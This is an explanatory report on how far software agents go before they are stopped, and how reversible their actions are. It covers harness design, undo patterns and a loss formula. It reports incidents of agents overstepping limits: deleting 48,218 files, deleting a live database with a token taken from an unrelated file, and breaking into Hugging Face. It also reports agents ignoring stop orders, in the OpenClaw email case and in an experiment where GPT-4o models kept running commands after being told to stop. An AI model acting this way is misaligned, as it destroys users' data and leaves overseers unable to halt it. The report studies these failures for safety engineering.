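# Stopping distance for software agents and the reversibility of digital actions

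## What a software agent does, and how its actions take effect

A software agent is a program in which a language model (software that produces text) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. When one of those steps is wrong, the agent usually keeps acting for a while before anything halts it. In that time it may pay an invoice or delete a folder, and some of its actions are irreversible. The delay is comparable to a car's stopping distance, which is how far the car travels after a hazard appears, first while the driver notices it and reaches for the brake, and then while the brakes bring the car to a stop.

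Database researchers have worked for decades on how to undo half-finished work, and much of the vocabulary for agents comes from them. But these ideas are useful only once the reader understands how a piece of text leads to a change in the world.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a person types a request to arrange a trip to Lisbon from 14 to 17 July, with a flight, a hotel and a rental car, pay for everything with the company card, and email the confirmation to the client there. The request involves five steps, in that order.

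A language model alone can do none of this, because it only outputs text. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permissions and handles a stop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many duties for the harness, including controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when execution may end.

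Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop between the harness and the model. The harness sends the model the person's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model returns a structured block of text, here the name of a flight-booking tool and the inputs "Lisbon, 14 July, one passenger". This block is a tool call, which is one request by the model to run a command, query a service, send a message or make a payment. The harness reads the call, runs the code behind the tool, and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The model's next reply contains the call for the hotel. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or something else, such as a length limit, ends it.

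The code behind the flight tool sends a message over the internet to the airline's booking service, which checks the details, writes a reservation into the airline's database and returns a reference number. The new reservation is the effect, meaning a change that a tool call makes outside the model.

Some tools run on the provider's servers instead of in the developer's own software. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution this way, and a single request can start several such operations before the developer's program receives any reply. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a similar server-side mode for its Bedrock service. The model executes nothing itself wherever the tool runs, but whose code runs the tool matters a good deal for stopping it. Developers can add a check just before their own code runs a tool, but when the provider runs it, they mostly choose beforehand whether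 to switch it on and read afterwards what it did.

### A request, until somebody else has it

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions involved in building such software, treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". Between the reply and the message to the airline, the harness can check the call against a set of rules, ask the person, or drop the call. Dropping it at this point has almost no consequences, since no seat has been sold. For the same reason, Joshi lets only calls that read data start before the model's reply is complete. A search for flights can begin early, and the harness throws away the results if the reply breaks off halfway, but a purchase has to wait for the full reply.

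Once the airline has received the call and acted on it, however, the reservation will remain even if the harness closes the connection or kills its own process, or the company uninstalls the agent, because the reservation is stored on the airline's machine. The only option left is to ask the airline to change or cancel it, on the airline's terms. There is little to ask for with the email, because the client's mail server has a copy and the client may have read it.

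If the connection drops after the message is sent but before the reference number comes back, the harness has no record of whether the seat is booked. Retrying could buy a second seat. Joshi therefore has the harness log every call with side effects before starting it. After a crash, the harness can then give the model a placeholder result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or pause the conversation until a person resolves the matter.

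Even a plain report that an action has stopped can be false. While Joshi's own harness was running a 30-second command in a mode that handles one request and then exits, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard signal to interrupt a program. The harness immediately recorded the command as aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. Three trials of one program are weak evidence about harnesses in general, but the command ran on the local machine, where a harness has far more control than it has over an airline.

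### Commit, rollback and compensation

Three terms describe where an action stands on the way from request to lasting effect, and what anyone can still do about it.

A commit is the point after which an effect is final or visible to others, and the system can no longer undo it automatically. While the airline's database is still putting the reservation together, the seat is provisional. At the commit, the seat disappears from the seat map other customers see.

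Rollback restores the earlier state exactly. If the airline's software finds before the commit that the passenger's name is missing, the database discards the half-made reservation and the seat map stays as it was.

Compensation is a later action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. The agent can cancel the flight after the commit and collect a refund. The airline's records then hold a booking and a cancellation, and the refund may be smaller than the fare.

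It would be convenient to have one rollback for the entire trip, but no single database holds the flight, the hotel and the car. Each company commits its own part. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers that also uses a travel booking, explains why restoring an old copy of the data is no way out: other people have changed the data in the meantime. Setting the hotel's records back by ten minutes would remove the unwanted room along with every other guest's booking from those ten minutes. So the designer has to write a specific undo for each step, with the business's own rules in it, and these undo steps can fail like any others. (Database researchers call a chain of steps built this way a saga.)

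Some steps cannot be effectively undone. Microsoft advises identifying them in advance and running them only after all the critical checks have passed, which is a good reason for the Lisbon agent to send its email last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that holds back agents' actions, uses nearly the same trip and grades its parts by reversibility: the flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the email is irreversible.

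### The agent's memory and the state of the world

An agent's own memory is much easier to undo. It consists largely of the conversation so far, which the harness stores and can cut back to any earlier point. The model has no other record of the task, so if the harness removes the last ten messages, the model's next reply will be based only on the messages before them.

*ClawGym II* (2026), research on training models inside harnesses, writes one step of an agent's work in a form that keeps the two things apart:

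(W′, o′, c′) = H(W, c, a)

Here *a* is the action in the model's reply, *c* is the context that the harness maintains, and *W* is the state of the workspace, such as the files on a disk. The harness, *H*, takes all three and produces a new workspace, a new context and an observation *o′* for the model to read. Since *W* and *c* are separate, restoring an earlier value of *c* does not change *W*. The booking also involves the records of the airline, the hotel, the rental company and the bank, which the equation does not represent separately. The harness can send requests that change those records, but it has no copy of them to restore.

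Even on one computer, restoring an agent's memory does not necessarily undo everything it did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a checkpoint before each message from the user, and a rewind command can return the conversation, the code or both to a chosen checkpoint. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command can restore the whole conversation and the files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but not files that Claude changed by running shell commands. It also usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts, or changes made outside the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep a version-control system as well.

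Rewinding only the agent's memory can make matters worse. If the Lisbon agent is returned to the moment before step one, its context contains no flight, so booking one seems sensible even though the airline already has the passenger on its list. Mohammadi and colleagues raise the underlying problem with agent frameworks that rely on checkpoints for recovery, which is that a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo actions such as the booking and the email.

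### How long agents run, and who is watching

In late 2026, agents work on far longer tasks than arranging a trip to Lisbon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agent can finish such a task much faster than the expert, which leaves a supervisor less time per action.

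People still step in often. OpenAI estimated that in October its coding agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But the attention available for each agent is shrinking, and the heaviest users run more agent work in a day than anyone reads. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work per day across parallel agents, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

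The way people supervise agents has also changed. Anthropic found in early 2026 that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, and also interrupt more often; CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the finding. Instead of checking each step beforehand, these users watch and interrupt, so they depend more on how quickly the agent stops. Companies look more hesitant where live systems are at stake. In an August 2026 survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards that within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the July figure at 75%. Such a steep fall in one month may be partly due to who responded.

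Most actions that agents take can be reversed. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a software vendor's summary of Anthropic's research, puts the share of irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, at 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a long session would average four irreversible ones, though the rate doesn't measure how much harm each could do.

### An error at step three

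In the Lisbon booking, the flight and hotel are correct. At step three, the agent takes the car rental dates from an older message in the conversation and reserves the car for June instead of July. The request is valid to the rental company, so its system returns a reference number without raising an error, and the loop continues to the payment and then the email.

If the person spots the wrong month and the agent halts before step four, the only damage is an unwanted reservation, which the rental company will probably cancel. If it halts a minute later, the card payment has gone through, and somebody has to get a refund for the car. After step five, the client has also received an email with the wrong dates. A second email can correct it, but the client may already have rearranged a week around those dates.

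Halting also doesn't settle what to do with the steps that succeeded. Microsoft's guide gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights and then cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. Cancelling the flights automatically would be a poor response when another hotel would do, and the guide leaves that choice to the customer. In the Lisbon case, automatically undoing the whole trip to fix a problem with the car would cancel a good flight and perhaps incur a hotel fee.

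When an agent goes wrong partway through a task, the lasting loss depends on how much more happens before it halts and how much of that people can undo. A stopping distance for agents must therefore measure the loss that remains after the agent has stopped and everything recoverable has been restored.

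## What stopping distance means for a software agent

A car at 30 metres per second, a little over 100 km/h, covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might need to see an obstacle and press the brake pedal. If the brakes then take 7 metres per second off its speed every second, the car travels another 64 metres before it comes to rest. With *v* for the speed, *t* for the reaction time and *a* for the deceleration, the whole distance is:

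d = v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 45 + 64 = 109 metres

The second part, the braking distance, grows with the square of the speed because a faster car takes longer to stop and covers more ground in each second of braking. Doubling the speed from 15 to 30 metres per second therefore raises the total stopping distance from about 39 metres to 109. Better brakes shorten only the braking distance, so at 30 metres per second even perfect brakes would leave the 45 metres the car travels before braking begins.

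Factory engineers use a similar sum to decide where to put a guard. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a machine such as a press, and the machine stops when a hand breaks one of the beams. The international standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance *S* between the curtain and the dangerous part:

S = K × T + C

Here *K* is the speed at which a hand or body approaches, *T* is the total time from the broken beam to the stopped machine, and *C* is an allowance for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the press stops 0.2 seconds after the beam is broken, and the allowance is 5 centimetres, then the curtain has to stand at least 45 centimetres in front of the press. The press stops without anyone having to react. If its brake wears and it takes longer to stop, the factory has to move the curtain farther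 from the press.

A train that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second, a tenth of the car's rate, needs about 640 metres to stop from the same speed, which is often further than the driver can see. Railway engineers therefore place a warning signal at least a full braking distance before the signal at which the train must stop. Where the signals are too close together for that, they lower the permitted speed. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the whole train. Perez recounts this in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping dangerous systems.

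### From metres to losses

An agent covers no ground, so its stopping distance has to be an amount of something else. The useful amount is loss. The stopping distance of a software agent is the unrecovered loss it causes between the first wrong action and the end of its last effect, whether people count that loss in files, euros or customers. For an agent that acts at a steady rate:

D = r × l × (notice time + decision time + halting time) + Q

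In this formula, *r* is the number of actions per second, *l* is the mean unrecovered loss per action, and *Q* is the loss from effects that the agent has already released or queued, which arrive even after it halts. The formula is this report's own, not an established standard. It combines the engineering rules above with the distinction in database research between effects that a system can still withdraw and effects that it cannot.

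An agent's stopping distance is calculated in the same way as the light-curtain rule, by multiplying speed by total stopping time and adding an allowance. Speed isn't squared, as it is in a car's braking distance, because an agent works at its full rate until it halts. If the stopping time stays the same, an agent that acts twice as fast takes twice as many actions before it halts, compared with the nearly threefold increase in stopping distance for a car at twice the speed.

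The loss per action counts only what nobody restores. If the rental company cancels the mistaken June booking from the Lisbon trip free of charge, the loss from that action is close to zero. So the stopping distance can shrink after the agent stops, and the final figure may not be known for days.

Notice time runs from the first wrong action until a person or a monitoring program detects that something is wrong. This can take a long time because many wrong actions look normal, as the June booking did to the rental company's system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

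The decision comes next, and it can take a long time even when the danger is plain. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The button would have worked immediately, so the halting time was close to zero and the delay came entirely from the people who could have pressed it.

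Halting time is the time between the order to stop and the end of the agent's effects. A harness can usually block the next tool call at once, but a call already running when the order is given is harder to stop. In Joshi's trials with Ctrl-C, a 30-second command ran to its end after the interruption, so the halting time was the rest of the 30 seconds.

*Q* covers only effects that arrive after the agent itself has halted, so that no loss is counted twice. For example, a batch of emails that the agent has already passed to a mail server will still go out, and so will a payment that it has scheduled for midnight.

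In many accidents nobody stops the system. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. In those cases the loss grows until the system finishes its work or has nothing left to damage. People probably succeed more often than this share suggests, because an incident that somebody stops early is less likely to make the news. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the authority to stop the system when the harm was economic or informational, and the technical means when it involved an agent.

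### Deleting 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online, so the case rests on press reports of one person's account. The fullest report, Antipov's Russian-language article *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), adds that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

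The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software that analyses historical stock-options data, and the first ten went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test its repairs without touching the working files. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. But the old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and emptied the folders it found there. Antipov reports that the script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror that the developer wanted deleted.

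Dividing 48,218 files by 103 seconds gives about 468 wrong deletions a second. Suppose somebody had been watching, and had needed 10 seconds to see the problem and 3 to decide, and that the script had then taken 2 seconds to die. Suppose also that every deleted file was lost for good, so that *l* is one file per deletion, and that nothing was waiting in a queue, so that *Q* is zero. Then:

D = 468 × 1 × (10 + 3 + 2) ≈ 7,000 files

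The three times are assumptions, and changing them one by one gives an idea of where improvement would be worth most.

| Change to the example | Files lost |
|---|---|
| No change | 7,000 |
| The script dies instantly | 6,100 |
| A backup restores half of the files | 3,500 |
| A monitoring program notices after 1 second | 2,800 |
| The script deletes 10 files a second | 150 |

Making the halt instant helps least, because the halt was already the shortest of the three delays. In the actual case there was no halt, because the script had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The notice time was longer than the whole accident, which is why all 48,218 files were lost instead of 7,000.

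Even a watchful supervisor might have struggled to notice the mistake within 10 seconds, since the job called for thousands of deletions. A supervisor watching only the counter would have had no reason for alarm until it passed 7,332, the number of files in the old mirror. At the script's overall pace of 539 deletions a second, that took nearly 14 seconds.

The agent did all of this by running one script, probably in a single tool call. The rate in the formula therefore has to count effects, not tool calls, or the agent would appear to have done almost nothing during those 103 seconds. For the same reason, a harness that checks for a stop order only between tool calls could not have acted on one during the run. If the agent's harness had handled an interruption the way Joshi's did, the halting time would have been the rest of the run.

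The loss per file was high because there was no other current copy. The developer admitted to not keeping one in a remote repository, and the script had also damaged the local folder where Git, the version-control program, stores a project's history. InternetUA explains that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the file history unrecoverable, and none of these reports mentions a later recovery. If there had been a complete copy on another machine, *l* would have been close to zero, and after the same 103 seconds the developer would only have had to spend some time copying files back.

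The formula can also run in the direction that railway engineers use, from an acceptable distance to a permitted speed:

r = (D − Q) / (l × total stopping time)

If the developer could accept losing 100 files and needed 15 seconds in all to stop the script, the limit would be about 7 deletions a second. The real script ran about 70 times faster. At the limit, though, deleting the 7,332 unwanted files would have taken about 18 minutes instead of 14 seconds. A developer who keeps a backup can let the script run at full speed.

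### No momentum, but one call can be enough

A car needs a braking distance because its brakes have to remove the energy of a moving mass. A program has no such energy, so the operating system can suspend it between one instruction and the next. An agent also usually isn't changing anything while it waits for the model's next reply. Pausing an agent can therefore be practically instant wherever its harness controls the running code.

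Pausing an agent can cause harm. If an agent halts after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, it may leave both databases unusable. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", which for an agent means that somebody can leave the halted task as it is without causing further harm. Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

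A more serious difference from the car is that the first wrong action may do all the damage. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Two first-hand accounts agree on how the deletion happened. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written a day later by Crane, the company's founder, describes the deletion and the thirty hours that followed. The other account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, comes from Railway, the hosting company whose servers held the database.

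The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is roughly a virtual disk. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume containing the live data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

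*Q* dominated in this accident, since nearly the whole loss came from an effect the agent had already released. Even if a supervisor had noticed within one second and the agent had halted instantly, the outcome would have been the same, because Railway's servers had already received the deletion request. Crane acted quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

The eventual recovery of the data made the loss much smaller. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's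 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces the post, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer had everything back. The stopping distance measured in records therefore fell from three months of data to approximately zero in three days, but in working time it was still a lost weekend for PocketOS and its customers, and perhaps more.

In Crane's account, PocketOS went 30 hours without an answer about recovery and was already running on the old backup by the end of that time. The press report *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) instead describes a 30-hour outage. It also says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Cursor was only using Anthropic's model.

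The recovery was also far from certain beforehand. Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back only days later. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" in another location in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Crane had believed from Railway's own documentation that they were gone.

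Had a person deleted the same volume through Railway's website, there would have been 48 hours in which to cancel. Railway has since given requests from programs the same delay. This leaves the agent's speed and the supervisor's reactions exactly as they were, and it still takes most of the loss out of the formula, because a deletion that somebody cancels in time costs almost nothing. (How long such an undo window has to be is a separate question, which depends on how fast people notice.)

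Slowing an agent shortens its stopping distance when the loss is spread over many actions, as with the 48,000 files. If a single action causes the whole loss, slowing the agent only delays that loss slightly.

There is an exception when something suspicious happens before the harmful call. The PocketOS agent first decided to delete a volume, then searched for a token, then took one from a file that had nothing to do with its job. A supervisor could have objected to any of these steps. If there are five such steps before the deletion and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to stop the agent, one step every two seconds leaves 10 seconds, which is too few, while one every four seconds leaves 20, which is enough to save the database. Neither account gives the timing of the steps, so nobody can say whether a slower pace would have saved PocketOS. It would have helped only if a person or a program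 had been watching and had recognised the search for a token as a warning.

The mean loss per action is also a poor guide for an agent that can make a call like this. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds makes three in a 15-second stopping time, so the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 2.4%, if wrong actions are no more likely than others to be irreversible. The average stopping distance looks tiny because most stops involve no loss, but a few might destroy a company's database. For an agent with access to something that valuable, it is more useful to know the largest loss a single call can cause.

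Permissions largely determine that figure. Crane says that Railway's tokens all carried blanket authority, so none could be limited to managing web addresses. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

### A stop order that did not work

In the third accident, the person in charge noticed the problem as it happened and immediately tried to stop it. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort an email inbox. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway, and Yue could not stop it from a phone. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, according to Yue's post of 23 February 2026, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac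 Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Screenshots in the same thread show Yue pleading with the agent and ordering it to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Halting time made up most of the stopping distance in this case. Yue had already noticed the deletions and decided to stop them before sending the first order from the phone, and the agent kept deleting until Yue reached the computer. Nobody has published how long that took or how many emails the agent deleted per second, so the loss can't be calculated as it was for the 48,000 files. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry, puts the number at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary, and Yue's post of 23 February gives no figure. It is also unclear whether Yue recovered the emails. If the agent only moved them to a trash folder, the lasting loss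 may have been very small.

Yue had reason to trust the agent, which had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can keep working. The summary can omit an instruction, which would explain why the agent did not ask before deleting. Compaction explains less well why the later orders had no effect, since those were new messages.

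One possible reason is that an order sent as a chat message is text for the model to read, so it works only if the harness delivers it in time and the model complies in its next reply. Ending the program at the computer requires neither. When engineers decide where to place a light curtain, they count the delay at every step from the beam breaking to the press stopping. The equivalent for an agent is the full time it takes to stop it from the device the supervisor will have at hand. Yue could stop the agent quickly from the keyboard, but the keyboard was in another room.

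### Speed and the time to react

A much larger argument about AI also starts from the car's reaction distance. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, an entry in the wiki of the research organisation AI Impacts, makes it in four steps. Advancing AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, and in particular to notice problems and respond before they become large, so faster change leaves them less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people have almost no part in them. A future that people do not help to choose is likely to be bad by their standards.

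Even if a single agent halts instantly and has nothing queued, its stopping distance is still its rate of action times the loss per action times the time a person needs to notice and decide. A supervisor with a perfect stop button and the car driver's reaction time of 1.5 seconds would still have lost about 700 files to the cleanup script. If agents become ten times faster and people's reaction time stays the same, the loss is ten times larger. A better stop button can't compensate for this, just as better brakes can't shorten the distance a car travels before the driver reacts.

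Most of the objections that AI Impacts lists concern the conclusion about humanity as a whole. For example, AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, or deliberate steering may not matter much to whether a civilisation survives. These objections are reasonable, and the third and fourth steps need much more support than a formula for one agent can give. But the objections do not affect the narrower point about supervising agents.

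One objection that does apply directly to agents is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of problems. If a monitoring program detects errors ten times sooner when the agent acts ten times faster, the loss stays the same. A light curtain already works this way, without a person involved.

How far this helps depends on what it takes to recognise the error. For the 48,000 files, a simple check would have been enough. Before each deletion, a program could have looked up the folder's real location on the disk and refused to delete anything outside the mirror. Such a check takes a tiny fraction of a second and gets faster along with the agent. The June car booking is different because nothing about the booking itself looks wrong. A monitoring program with access to the original request could compare the dates, and a capable model might well catch the mistake. But if the person had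 never written the dates down, no program could detect that they were wrong. The error would go unnoticed until somebody checked, and a faster agent would have done more by then.

Faster detection can do harm when it raises false alarms. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. A monitoring program that halts an agent at every unusual burst of deletions would also have halted a correct cleanup of the mirror. A supervisor who sees many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the program off.

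To prevent a loss like the deletion of the PocketOS database, the monitor also has to examine the request before the harness sends it. A monitor that runs afterward can easily detect the deletion within nine seconds, but can only report the loss.

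## What happens when a running agent is told to stop

Stopping an agent is an everyday event. In about three weeks of one person's use of the harness that Joshi built, the logs recorded 320 completed turns and 40 that the person stopped. (A turn is all the work between a message from the person and the moment the harness hands control back.)

When someone tells an agent to stop, its work may be running in several places, and each has to stop separately. Suppose a company's agent is chasing unpaid invoices when somebody presses Stop. The model is writing its next reply, and a script on the company's server is updating the accounts. A second agent, started by the first, is drafting letters. A batch of reminders is scheduled for midnight, and a bank is processing a refund that the agent requested.

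### From the stop button to the bank

The model is the easiest part to stop. The harness closes the connection carrying the reply and discards the unfinished text, which has not yet changed anything outside the model. When Joshi interrupted a reply halfway, the harness ended at once, though this was a single trial.

The harness then has to make sure that no further tool call starts. Checking for a stop order once per step is simple, but a call can start between two checks. Checking just before every tool call and every new request to the model prevents this. The harness also has to remove any open questions to the person. If the agent had asked for permission to write off a debt and the question stays on the screen, a late click on "Allow" could write off the debt after the stop. Joshi lists this among the ways a stop can go wrong, along with a harness that receives the order while waiting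 to retry a failed request and treats the order as another failure.

The script is a separate program, so the harness has to ask the operating system to end it and any programs it started. This step failed in Joshi's Ctrl-C trials, where a 30-second command ran to its end after the harness had reported it as aborted. The harness waited for the command and then exited with code 0, which programs use to report success. Time limits had the same fault. In one trial, the harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command still finished and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

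Killing the whole harness abruptly worked better. In three other trials, the running command stopped too. But in 15 of 88 runs of various kinds, a program started by a tool was still running a second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long these programs kept running.

All of these trials used a private program that its author is still repairing, with scripted replies in place of a real model, so they don't measure how common the fault is in commercial products. But they show that a person can't rely on the word "aborted" on a screen to mean that a command has stopped. If the person later resumes the conversation and the harness wrongly reports to the model that the script never finished, the model may well run the script again and update the accounts twice.

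A helper runs its own loop of model requests and tool calls. In Joshi's design, stopping the main agent also stops its helpers. This worked in tests, but a command that a helper started early can keep running after the stop. The harness may have no way to stop a helper that runs on another company's servers.

The agent has handed the midnight reminders to a scheduler, a program that starts jobs at set times, so they will go out even if someone has deleted the agent by then. To stop them, a person has to know that the job exists and remove it. Restarting the harness can also bring work back. Joshi warns that a harness may keep a marker so that it can resume after a crash, and that if this marker survives a deliberate stop, the next restart continues the stopped work.

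The refund is in the bank's hands, so the harness can only ask the bank to cancel it.

### Where somebody can halt an agent

Perez takes a broader view of the same problem and lists six sites where someone could halt a running agent. Different organisations control these sites, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

| Site | What a halt there ends | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
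|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New replies and tool calls | Calls the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The connections to tools and services | The agent's access to one tool | The agent's program, which may retry or use another tool | The company using the agent |
| The server that runs the agent's program | That copy of the program | The possibility of starting it elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
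| The servers that run the model | All answers from the model | The agent's program and the calls it has sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Access to computing power | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Effects on other machines, and perhaps damaged logs | Electricity company or data centre |

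The list is not complete. In July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez counts this channel as another site. Closing it would have cut the agents off from each other, but each could have continued alone.

The second row is probably the most useful for the company in the example. An agent's program is ordinary software that needs passwords or digital keys to use other services, and Perez points out that revoking them works whatever the model writes. If the company revokes the key for its bank account, the bank will refuse new requests from the agent, its helpers and any scheduled job that uses the same key. But the bank may still complete the refund it has already accepted. A halt at any of the six sites does not undo effects that have already reached another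 system.

### Why a cancel message can arrive too late

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. The harness's side of the connection is the client, and the program that offers the tool is the server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a page of the version dated 28 July 2026, describes how a client cancels a request. If the server runs on the same computer, the client sends it a notification with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. Over the web, the client closes the connection it was using to wait for the answer, and the server must treat that as a cancellation.

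Suppose the invoice agent uses such a server to make the refund. A message takes 50 milliseconds to travel each way, and the server needs 200 milliseconds to process the refund. The request arrives after 50 milliseconds, the refund goes through at 250, and the client receives confirmation at 300. Any cancellation the client sends after 200 milliseconds arrives too late. For the last 100 milliseconds, the request still looks unfinished to the client, but nobody can stop it. This period lasts as long as a message takes to travel there and back, or longer if the server has passed the request on to a bank, because the client's cancellation goes only to the server.

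A cancellation that arrives in time may still have no effect. The standard only recommends that the server stop working on the request, and it allows the server to ignore the notification if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel.

The client usually gets no confirmation of whether a cancelled request actually stopped. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server should not answer a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any answer that arrives anyway. This keeps the software simple, but the ignored answer could be the only message containing the refund's reference number. After a cancellation, the refund may have gone through, stopped halfway or never started, and the harness has to check with the bank to find out. Logging late answers would give the harness a better starting point for that check.

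A network failure can have the same result as a stop order. A server on the web must treat a lost connection as a cancellation, so a laptop that loses its wireless signal unintentionally cancels its request. The same version also removed the ability to resume a broken response stream and have missed messages resent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that still needs an answer has to make a new request, which risks issuing a second refund.

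### Asking the model itself

A person can also tell the model to stop, as the Meta director did from a phone while an agent deleted her emails. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how well this works. The agents had a single tool, which ran commands on a remote server. Their harmless job was to check the server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

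Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stopped in none of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, which was roughly the rest of the job. The position of the notice affected only whether they mentioned it. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials where it came as a message, usually after finishing the job, and in none of the 20 where it appeared in the output.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 trials (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%) when the notice appeared in the command's output. GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. The two OpenAI models complied much more often before they had started work. In a separate experiment, a login notice prohibited automated access to the server. GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o mini in all 20, but Gemini withdrew in only 11 of 20.

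A model may be right to ignore an order that it finds in a command's output, because attackers hide instructions there. Munirathinam concedes that a malicious server could use the same notice to manipulate an agent. But this can't explain the trials with a message in the conversation. The job also only read information, so the extra commands did no damage, and the experiment doesn't show what the models would have done in the middle of a deletion.

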